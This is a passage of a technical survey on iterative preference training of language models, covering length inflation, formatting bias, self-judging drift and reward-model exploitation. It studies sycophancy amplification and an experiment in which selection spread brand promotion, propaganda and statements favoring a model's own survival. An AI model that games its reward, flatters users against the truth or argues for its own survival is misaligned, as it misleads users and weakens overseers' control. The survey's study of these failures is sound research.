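Yuan and colleagues' answers grew by 42% in one round and 64% in the next. This looks like compounding, but constant pressure can produce the same pattern. Suppose a frozen reward model pays a fixed bonus per character, the reference resets every round, and the original lengths follow a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of very long answers. By the formula for repeated rounds, k rounds multiply the probability of an answer with ℓ characters by exp(kbℓ), where b is the bonus divided by β. The mean length becomes

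m / ( 1 − k·b·s )

where m is the original mean and s is the scale of the distribution, which sets how far its tail stretches. If b·s is 0.25, answers that start at 1,400 characters grow to about 1,900, then 2,800, then 5,600. One round with a third of the original β would also reach 5,600.

### From 1,400 characters to 5,600

Liu and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. In round one, they trained on the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. In rounds two and three, the latest model wrote two answers per prompt and Starling-RM-34B ranked them. Because each round started from the latest model and also used it as the reference, while the reward model stayed frozen, optimization pressure could in theory accumulate without limit.

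Under plain iterative DPO, the average answer reached about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues found pointless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning in such answers. One of their examples, a long reply about why the moon is visible by day, includes the claim that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

The benchmarks disagree about whether this model had improved.

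| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of plain DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The paper's text gives the plain model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%. The 12% is probably the 12.1-point gap between the raw win rate of 57.6% and the length-controlled rate.

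Even 45.5% may be too high, because the length correction is unreliable when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. The model's Arena-Hard score fell four points between round one and round three, more than the benchmark's usual margin of error. Two more rounds therefore seem to have made the model worse on hard questions while nearly doubling its raw AlpacaEval score.

Liu and colleagues also report average reward-model scores of −6.57, −5.28 and −4.31 for the three training sets as a sign that the model's answers improved. The first average is for answers from the Nectar dataset, and only the other two are for the policy's answers, after rounds one and two of the run with the length penalty. The proxy reward rose by about one point between those rounds, but the averages don't show whether it kept rising in the run without the penalty as Arena-Hard scores fell.

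### Length bias in the judge

The usual explanation is that the judge prefers long answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that rounds make this worse: a long answer wins, training makes such answers more common, and the next round starts from a wordier policy. In their own method, this is easy to trace. The reward in each round is the policy's implicit reward, β log(π_t/π_{t−1}), which measures what the previous round changed. If every round reached its optimum, the next policy would be

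π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · π_t(y) / π_{t−1}(y)

Each round would then repeat the previous round's shift, including any shift toward longer answers. A single round against the original implicit reward with a smaller β would have the same optimum, so in theory the pressure accumulates across rounds but does not compound.

There is good evidence that some judges favor longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward modeling was a major source of length bias, and that a larger reward model was only slightly more accurate. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained with DPO on preferences from a simple rule based on model size.

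Best-of-n sampling is a cleaner test of the judge's effect on length, because the policy doesn't change. When Liu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B to choose among answers from their final model, the average length rose from 2,045 characters to 2,259 with 8 samples and 2,340 with 64, so Starling does seem to score longer answers higher.

PairRM doesn't show the same preference. When Wu and colleagues had it choose the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. For the three SPPO models, the same selection raised the average by less than 50 characters. Yet every multi-round Mistral run trained on PairRM's labels produced longer answers. PairRM may still contribute to this growth, because DPO also uses the lowest-scoring answer, which could be unusually short. But the results suggest that part of the growth comes from how the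 loss uses the labels.

Shen and colleagues ran one round of DPO with PairRM as the judge and varied only the source of the training answers. The trained model's responses averaged 1,623 characters when those answers had been written by other models for a public dataset, and 2,198 when they came from the policy itself.

### How the DPO loss can add length

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the log ratio in the DPO loss is a sum too:

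log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_i log( π(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) )

where y_i is the i-th token and y_<i is everything before it. A change of 22 nats takes 0.22 nats per token in a 100-token answer but only 0.055 in a 400-token answer. Training can therefore satisfy the loss with smaller changes per token when the answers are long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also traces the problem to the loss itself.

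DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, which also affects when the model stops. Every token except the last involves continuing the answer rather than ending it, and DPO makes those continuations more likely in the preferred answer and less likely in the rejected one. These effects roughly cancel when the answers are the same length, but a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer has 100 more continuations to reinforce. The loss therefore amplifies any length difference between the answers the judge prefers and those it rejects.

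Shen and colleagues' multi-round runs give some evidence that summing log-probabilities over tokens doesn't fully explain the growth in length. SimPO, a variant of DPO, averages over tokens instead by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length, yet it produced much longer answers than the other losses. The comparison is confounded because SimPO also has no reference policy, so the model may have moved further from its starting point.

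Shen and colleagues propose that responses grow longer because the same policy generates both answers in each preference pair, and these answers tend to be nearly identical. Their self-generated pairs averaged 0.86 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.64 for pairs from the public dataset. Similar answers are hard for the reward model to rank, but DPO still trains the policy to favor one over the other. Shen and colleagues suspect that the resulting gradients are too large and lead to long, uninformative answers.

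This account needs a reason why the errors favor length, since random errors would mostly cancel. One possible reason is that a small bias matters more when the real differences in quality are small. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 points to the longer answer, and the quality gap between two answers is normally distributed around zero. The longer answer wins 58% of the time if the gap's standard deviation is one point, and 84% if it falls to 0.2 because the policy's answers have become more similar. A policy whose answers grow more alike every round could drift toward longer answers this way even if the judge stayed the same, although the bonus might also shrink if the lengths became more alike.

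Another possible explanation for the growth in length is that DPO moves probability away from both the preferred and rejected answers. Shen and colleagues saw both become less likely during training with one version of their loss. That probability has to go to other answers, and less likely answers are usually longer. In their data, the correlation between length and log-probability was −0.69.

*S-SPPO* provides some evidence on near-identical pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that PairRM often gives an extreme win probability even when two answers have a similarity above 0.9. They replaced its win probability P with

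½ + (1 − S) · (P − ½)

where S is the similarity, so that a pair with S = 0.86 keeps only 14% of its original margin. Scores improved, but answers were longer than under SPPO in every round. Overconfident labels on similar pairs therefore may not be what makes answers longer. The method also pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, though, which may have added length of its own.

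The choice of training settings and checkpoints can also make responses longer. Wu and colleagues tuned their DPO and IPO runs in each round to maximize the win rate according to PairRM, which also labeled the training data. Yuan and colleagues chose checkpoints using Claude 2's preferences. If the judge model is biased toward long answers, this selection can favor checkpoints that produce them, even when the training labels are balanced.

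### Penalizing length in the loss

Liu and colleagues adopted the length term that Park and colleagues had introduced for single-round DPO. Write m for the preferred answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's, and c for the penalty per token. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β·m + c·( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Liu and colleagues used c = 0.02 from round two on. At the start of a round m is zero, and without the length term every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the weight drops to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, so the policy learns about seven times as much from the pair.

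To see where this leads, suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r. At the optimum, the expression inside σ equals the difference in reward, which gives

β·m = ( r(y⁺) − c·|y⁺| ) − ( r(y⁻) − c·|y⁻| )

The policy therefore behaves as if its reward were r − c·|y|. If the reference resets every round, the penalty accumulates at the same rate as the reward, so a penalty large enough to offset the judge's bias in one round would also offset it in later rounds.

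In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the penalty kept answers near 2,000 characters, and the model did better than plain iterative DPO on every measure except raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, it scored 20.7, compared with 22.1 for one round of DPO. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three, below the starting model's 72.0%.

The penalty may have taught the model to skip steps, since most of that fall came in round two, when the penalty began. But Liu and colleagues don't report GSM8K for the plain run, so the rounds themselves could have caused the fall. Yuan and colleagues used no length penalty, and their model's GSM8K score also fell over two rounds of DPO, from 60.3% to 57.7%, while its answers more than doubled in length.

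AIPO doesn't measure length at all. Shen and colleagues write s_θ for the log of how much more probable the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the policy, and s_ref for the same quantity under the reference. Ordinary DPO uses β(s_θ − s_ref). Their version is

−log σ( β · ( s_θ − (1 + α) · s_ref ) ) − ( λ / |y⁺| ) · log π_θ(y⁺ | x)

with α between 0.03 and 0.07. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the preferred answer from losing probability. Without that term, the same steps as before give an optimum of

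π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α) · exp( r(y)/β )

The coefficient therefore sharpens the reference toward answers that already have high probability under it, which are mostly shorter, so it acts as a mild, indirect length penalty. Shen and colleagues measured about 0.27 nats per token on Mistral 7B's own answers. At that value, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the penalty is roughly 0.0014 per token, compared with Liu and colleagues' 0.02. If the reference resets every round, the sharpening accumulates and may make answers somewhat less varied.

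On Mistral 7B, AIPO scored higher than SPPO on both AlpacaEval measures and about the same on Arena-Hard, but its answers were 260 characters longer. On Llama 3 8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters, while SPPO reached 38.8% with 2,066, and the two again scored about the same on Arena-Hard. Shen and colleagues chose the round with the highest Arena-Hard score, so the comparison doesn't cover any later rounds. They also found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

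### Choosing shorter winners

Instead of changing the loss, developers can change which answers win. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward before forming pairs:

r_LR(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − c·|y|

where |y| now counts characters. They choose c so that the preferred and rejected answers have about the same average length. In round one with Zephyr 7B, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer without the penalty. Setting c = 0.023 reduced the difference to −21. They compared this with the length term in the loss, using only data generated by the policy.

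| Method, one round | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| Reward penalty, c = 0.023 per character | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Reward penalty, c = 0.046 per character | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Length term in the loss, coefficient 0.02 | 2,629 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| Length term in the loss, coefficient 0.05 | 2,030 | 16.1 | 16.0 |

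In theory, the two methods can have the same optimum, but the reward penalty did better here, likely because it changes which answers are paired. With 16 answers per prompt, the penalty can often select a good short answer as the preferred one, while the length term can only reduce the weight of a pair in which a long answer was already preferred. Doubling the penalty cut the answers to 876 characters and lowered even the length-controlled win rate, probably because the answers lost useful content.

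Length control didn't prevent a later decline in win rates. In round three of DICE, the raw and length-controlled win rates both fell sharply on Zephyr and Llama 3, with Llama 3's length-controlled rate dropping from 27.6% to 20.6%. Length is an unlikely explanation, because a return to longer answers would normally have raised the raw rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Win rates also fell in Umer and colleagues' online runs, while length hardly changed.

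*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a selection rule that needs no penalty. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, answers that score at least

(1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min

count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the longest one in a matching range at the bottom. With scores from 2 to 5 and ρ = 0.4, the top range starts at 3.8 and the bottom range ends at 3.2.

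Over four rounds, response length stayed close to 2,000 characters while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores rose. The rule may be only part of the reason length stayed stable. When the researchers turned it off for the fourth round of a run without the extra judge training, answers averaged 2,063 characters instead of 2,005, and the length-controlled win rate was 34.7% instead of 35.5%. These differences are small, but turning the rule off in every round could have had a larger effect.

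### When longer answers are better

A direct way to tell padding from useful detail is to train a second policy against the same reward model with length control, then compare the two policies' held-out scores. If the shorter answers score equally well, the extra text added little.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, made this comparison in continuous online training with GRPO. They multiplied the reward R by a factor that shrinks with length:

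R · 1 / ( 1 + a·ℓ/ℓ̄ )

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group and a is 0.33. Subtracting a length penalty would reward shortening bad answers as much as shortening good ones, so the policy could raise its total reward by writing very little. Multiplication makes the benefit larger for better answers. Cutting the length from 1.5 times the group average to half the average raises the final reward by about 0.17 for an answer with R = 0.9, but by only 0.02 for one with R = 0.1.

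| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with the length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

The extra 1,000 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard brought no benefit, and the longer answers came with a lower score on AlpacaEval, where most questions are everyday ones. The results were similar for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, except that ordinary GRPO slightly raised its AlpacaEval score. Most of the length that ordinary training added in these runs was therefore padding, even though the training also made the models better at hard questions.

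In *RLHF Workflow*, adding a length penalty to the reward improved the length-controlled win rate and some academic scores but lowered the score on Chat-Arena-Hard. Either the harder questions needed some of the detail that the shorter answers left out, or the benchmark's judge was also biased toward long answers. Checking which facts and steps the shorter answers omitted would help distinguish these explanations.

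Character counts alone can't show whether a response is verbose, because a short answer can repeat itself and a long one may contain nothing unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty treats length and verbosity as the same thing. They suggest training a separate reward model to recognize verbosity, but the policy could exploit that model too.

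## Changes in style and in self-judging across rounds

Even when length is controlled, other aspects of a policy's behavior can change. Over several rounds it may use more lists and bold type, agree with users more often, or give nearly the same answer every time. Some of these changes lower held-out scores, but in other cases the answers look different while held-out scores stay level or improve.

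### Lists, bold type and emoji

Many judges reward formatting even when it adds no content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that used a particular format, removed the format, and had seven preference models compare the two versions. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold type in 89.5% of 200 pairs and emoji in 86.75%. An open reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, preferred bold type in 95.5% of pairs but emoji in only 15%. The style that becomes more common during a training run therefore depends on the judge.

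Very little data is needed to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with the format from a set of about 71,600 preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format and the two answers were otherwise the same. Adding about 500 pairs with bold type, 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. So few pairs are enough because the other pairs contain no evidence about the format.

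They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model with both biases. One version had a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts, and another had three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, with the reference model reset every round. The table gives percentages. HumanEval is a programming test, and MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
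|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| One round of DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

In the three-round run, this drift was visible but did not lower the measured scores. The length-controlled win rate rose every round (20.7%, 28.3% and 33.1%), and scores on tasks with checkable answers stayed level or improved slightly. Some of the rise in win rate may come from formatting, since the judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo and may favor formatted answers.

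The first of the three rounds produced about as much formatting bias as the single round on three times as many prompts. More data from the starting model therefore added little bias, while fresh answers and a new reference in the later rounds added a lot. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining, because both runs used the same β, and under the β/k rule the three rounds together also optimized more strongly than the single round.

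### How selection amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a trait can spread even if nobody meant to reward it. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. One full round of KL-penalized training changes the trait's frequency by

Cov( g(y), exp( r(y)/β ) ) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β), and both the average and the covariance are over answers from the policy before the round. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty weight.) The trait becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with high values of exp(r/β), whatever the reason. They prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling.

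The formula is simpler for a trait that is either present or absent. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait and m₀ the average among the others. A round multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. If rounds repeat with resets and this ratio is 5 each time, a trait that starts in 1% of answers reaches 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. As with length, growth can appear to accelerate even when the pressure is constant.

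In the three-round run, bold type grew more slowly than it would have under constant pressure, which would multiply its odds by the same factor each round. If round one raised bold type to about 4.2% of answers, as the single large round did, that round multiplied the odds by about 12. Two more rounds at that rate would have put bold type in 86% of answers, but the actual figure was 26.9%. The same calculation predicts lists in 80% of answers, but the actual figure was 55.6%. These estimates are rough, partly because some prompts never call for a list, but they give no sign that the bias grew faster than constant pressure would predict.

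A trait can also become rarer in early rounds and more common later, so a check after round one can miss the increase. Suppose that 10% of answers flatter the user. One in ten of these gets a reward of 3 and the rest get 0, while all non-flattering answers get 0.5. With β = 5, the first round reduces flattery slightly, to 9.8%, because flattering answers score lower on average. After five rounds with resets and the same reward model, flattery has risen to 16.4% because the few high-scoring flattering answers have become much more common.

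Shapira and colleagues apply the theory to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief conveyed by the prompt. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to favor agreement over correctness, and optimization then amplifies it. The effect is small when the policy initially almost never agrees with the false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and behavior drifted in every configuration. The analysis covers a single round, so steady growth in sycophancy over several rounds is a prediction of the formula rather than an observed result.

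They also derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement. Applying it requires reliably recognizing agreement with a false belief, which may be difficult. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove biases from five reward models, including some of the best available. For each bias, they computed the difference between the model's average internal activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it. They then removed the direction of that difference from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but sycophancy and a preference for the writing styles of particular language models resisted this simple correction.

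The uncertainty bias could make a policy overconfident. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". If nothing else in the reward opposes this bias, each round of selection would make such admissions rarer. The length bias has reversed in several newer reward models, which penalized correct answers for being wordy. A policy trained against one of these might give shorter answers every round. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies, so both effects remain untested.

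### A trait tied to quality

A trait can become more common even when the judge penalizes it, if the policy's better answers tend to have it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the top and bottom answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

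When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training data, only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favor the keyword, and PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether retraining in rounds would remove the bias. In each new round, the best policy from the previous round wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the new pairs and all the earlier ones, then ran PPO again from the original policy.

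The keyword spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one, but more slowly in round four. Round five largely suppressed it, and the win rate against the original policy also rose more slowly in that round. The policy restarted every round, so only the data and the reward model changed between rounds. The table shows how the data changed.

| Which answers contain the keyword | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
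|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 41.21% | 28.52% | 22.48% | 18.32% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 34.38% | 49.69% | 59.41% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 37.03% | 27.77% | 22.22% | 18.56% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

After round one, the best policy used the keyword in almost every answer, so most new pairs had it on both sides. Such pairs give the reward model no evidence about whether the keyword is good or bad. As the pooled data grew from 5,120 pairs to 15,360, the number of pairs that favored the keyword rose from about 2,100 to 2,600, while the number that counted against it stayed at about six.

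The new labels therefore diluted the bias without contradicting it. They probably helped by teaching the reward model to recognize quality among answers that all had the keyword, so it relied less on the keyword to account for preferences in the older pairs. This corrects a bias slowly and has the same weakness as retraining in Gauthier and colleagues' linear example. Pairs that differed only in the keyword would correct the bias directly.

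The drop in win rate also follows from the setup. Nearly all of the original policy's good answers mentioned "AI", so once the reward model no longer favored the keyword, training had few good answers without it to reinforce.

Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models as outside judges for best-of-n sampling. In matched pairs, all four scored answers without the keyword higher, but the keyword still became more common as n increased because the answers containing it were much better. Its frequency rose from 11.0% with one sample to 33.2% with 16 when the researchers made the quality difference small, but didn't rise when they made the difference negligible.

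This drift was visible but didn't lower quality as judged by GPT-4.1, since win rate rose along with the keyword. But GPT-4.1 also labeled the training data, and a harmful habit may not show up in a measure of general quality. In separate best-of-n tests, the same procedure amplified promotion of particular brands, political propaganda and statements that favored the model's own survival. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between trait and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. Because of the restarts, their experiment also doesn't show how a trait grows when DPO continues from the latest weights.

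### When the policy is its own judge

When the judge changes with the policy, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, rising scores can mean better answers, a more lenient judge, or both.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* separates changes in the judge from changes in the answers. The policy graded each of its answers 11 times on a five-point scale. In the first two of four rounds, it also acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two gradings of the same answer, and DPO trained it toward the winning grading. When successive judges scored answers from the same fixed model, the mean score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds, an increase that came entirely from the judge.

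The meta-judge explains much of this. It chose the grading with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. It also became more likely to choose whichever grading came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after round two, but it could still change because it shared its weights with the policy.

They measured how often the judge agreed with human rankings on 190 held-out prompts, and compared the run with one that had no judge training. All figures are percentages.

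| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, judge trained | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with people, judge not trained | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Length-controlled win rate, judge trained | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate, judge not trained | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

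The judge's agreement with people peaked in round two and then fell back to about where it started, but the win rate kept rising. Inflated scores don't necessarily damage training, because DPO uses only the ranking of answers to the same prompt. They become a problem when most answers score close to 5 and the judge can no longer separate them. Scores did approach the maximum, but held-out results still improved over four rounds.

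In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found a much worse outcome when they used the policy's implicit reward, measured against the original model, as the judge. They trained Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters, mostly on prompts from reasoning and knowledge tests. The table gives average accuracy on five such tests after each round of DPO. A dash marks a round they didn't run, and CREAM is their modified method.

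| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3, external judge | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | — | — | — |
| Llama 2, implicit reward | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | — | — | — |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | — | — | — |
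| Llama 2, external judge | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | — | — | — |

This drift clearly lowered held-out scores. Wang and colleagues blame bias that accumulates in the judge, but their own measurements suggest that the process was more like training on noise than steadily exploiting one error. If every round reached its optimum, the policy would keep ranking answers in the same order, because each implicit reward would be a scaled-up copy of the last. They measured the agreement between successive rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For Llama 3, τ was −0.22 between the starting model and the round-one model, and −0.08 between rounds one and two, so the policy was learning from labels that kept changing.

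CREAM uses this disagreement to weaken the labels. It converts τ into a consistency rate C = (τ + 1)/2, and the loss for each pair becomes

C · L(y⁺ preferred) + (1 − C) · L(y⁻ preferred)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. At the minimum, the policy implies a preference of C for the winner instead of 100%. In round two for Llama 3, C was 0.73. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two log ratios then settles at about 10 nats instead of growing without limit.

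CREAM therefore weakens the labels in each round as well as filtering out unreliable ones. Wang and colleagues partly separated the two effects by replacing the measured C with the best constant they could find. For Llama 2, this gave 50.0% after two rounds, almost as good as CREAM, so weaker labels alone prevented nearly all of the damage. For Llama 3, the constant gave 81.3%, about two points below CREAM. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because a judge that repeats the same mistake every round would get a high C.

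An external judge prevented the collapse on Llama 2, but Llama 3's average still fell by a point in round two and its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 76.0%. This judge combined a separate reward model with the tests' own answer labels, so it was better than a learned reward model alone. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the researchers used Starling-RM-34B as the external judge for one round. The length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging and 25.5% before the round. They suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the lower result.

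### Less variety, higher accuracy

Repeated selection can narrow a policy's answers even when the reward has no learned errors. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) first fine-tuned models on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and an automatic check marked each final answer correct or incorrect. They then ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, fine-tuned on the correct answers, or alternated between the two methods.

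Accuracy mostly rose for four or five rounds and then leveled off or slipped. With DPO, Mistral 7B rose from 61.8% on GSM8K to a best of 71.0%. Over the same rounds, its answers to any one problem became more alike in wording, meaning and equations. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers, and with all three training methods. A flawed solution can still reach the right final answer, but there was no reward model to explain the loss of variety. The loss is closer to the collapse that Chen, He and colleagues predict when the preferences are accurate.

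The gains came mainly from choosing better among answers the model could already write. Wu, Li and Liu looked at problems that a later model solved on its first attempt but the initial fine-tuned model did not. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the initial model solved nearly all of them.

Wu, Li and Liu also tested whether models trained on GSM8K could solve harder algebra problems. Repeated fine-tuning on correct answers lowered overall accuracy. Repeated DPO raised it but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems, and they conclude that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The wider gap alone doesn't establish this, because the gap would also widen if accuracy rose on both, for example from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 8% to 9% on hard ones.

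Neither a benchmark that takes one answer per prompt nor a user who reads only one answer can detect a loss of variety. But the loss affects the next round, because selection can change how common a trait is only if some answers have it and others don't. Wolf and colleagues blame a similar loss of variety for the collapsed policies that never recovered.

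## Human ratings and user feedback across rounds

The clearest sign of exploitation across rounds in human ratings comes from a machine-translation experiment with a frozen reward model. Reward rose in the second round, but human ratings were better after the first round than after the second. Developers who collected new human labels in every round reported steadier progress, though they seldom published human ratings for each round.

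### Translation with a frozen reward model

Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trained small translation models with a form of multi-round rejection sampling. Each round began with a Grow step, in which the latest model wrote many translations of every source sentence and a reward model scored them. Several Improve steps followed, each with a higher threshold than the last. Each step discarded the translations that scored below its threshold and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The number of Improve steps largely determines how hard a round optimizes.

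The weights continued from round to round, and the reward model never changed. These are the average rewards, out of 100, for German-to-English translation.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Second Grow step, three more Improve steps | 83.1 |

Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6. Every version beat the supervised baseline, but their ranking by human rating didn't match their ranking by reward. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that one Grow step is best on human ratings, even though further Grow steps keep raising the reward.

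That is reward-model exploitation, but it doesn't show that chaining the rounds caused it. The model with two Grow steps also went through about seven Improve steps instead of four, and trained on samples from 32 million generated translations instead of 16 million. A fair control would have continued the first round until its reward reached 83.1.

The thresholds suggest that the second round mostly finished removing the low-scoring translations that the first had begun to filter out. By the fourth Improve step, the filter kept only translations that scored at least 90. A model that copied those translations perfectly would have averaged more than 90, and a second round with the same thresholds would have had nothing left to remove. The actual average was 77.8, so the second round still had many low-scoring translations to remove.

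The reward model had faults that a policy could exploit. It sometimes scored a translation higher when the researchers repeated the sentence, and it scored poor translations erratically, probably because it had learned mostly from good ones. Training with a KL penalty toward the supervised model did well with human raters, which again suggests that the strength of the optimization matters.

BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, would have missed the problem because it didn't change under ReST. It fell by nearly eight points under PPO, even though PPO reached a reward of only 71.6. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human labels for the latest translations, but they didn't try it.

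### New human labels in every round

Anthropic had already used that approach for a chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a roughly weekly cycle. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the old ones, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy against it instead of continuing the last one. This combines pooled labels with restarts, as in the most successful simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

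Bai and colleagues adopted this cycle because their reward model became less well calibrated as scores rose. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose its higher-scoring answers as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. They attribute the decline to a shortage of labels on high-scoring answers. The latest policy produces many such answers.

They also compared the reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' choices at several points during training. They expressed the choices as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A one-point lead in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the two measures can be compared directly. Crowdworkers preferred the trained policies, whose Elo scores rose substantially but didn't match the predictions. Retraining therefore didn't eliminate the gap between proxy reward and human judgment.

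A controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that the newer labels helped. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings but different reward models. The first reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The second was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early models, early models with best-of-n selection, and policies from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. As in the simulations, labels on answers from improved policies helped more than the same number of labels on the original model's answers.

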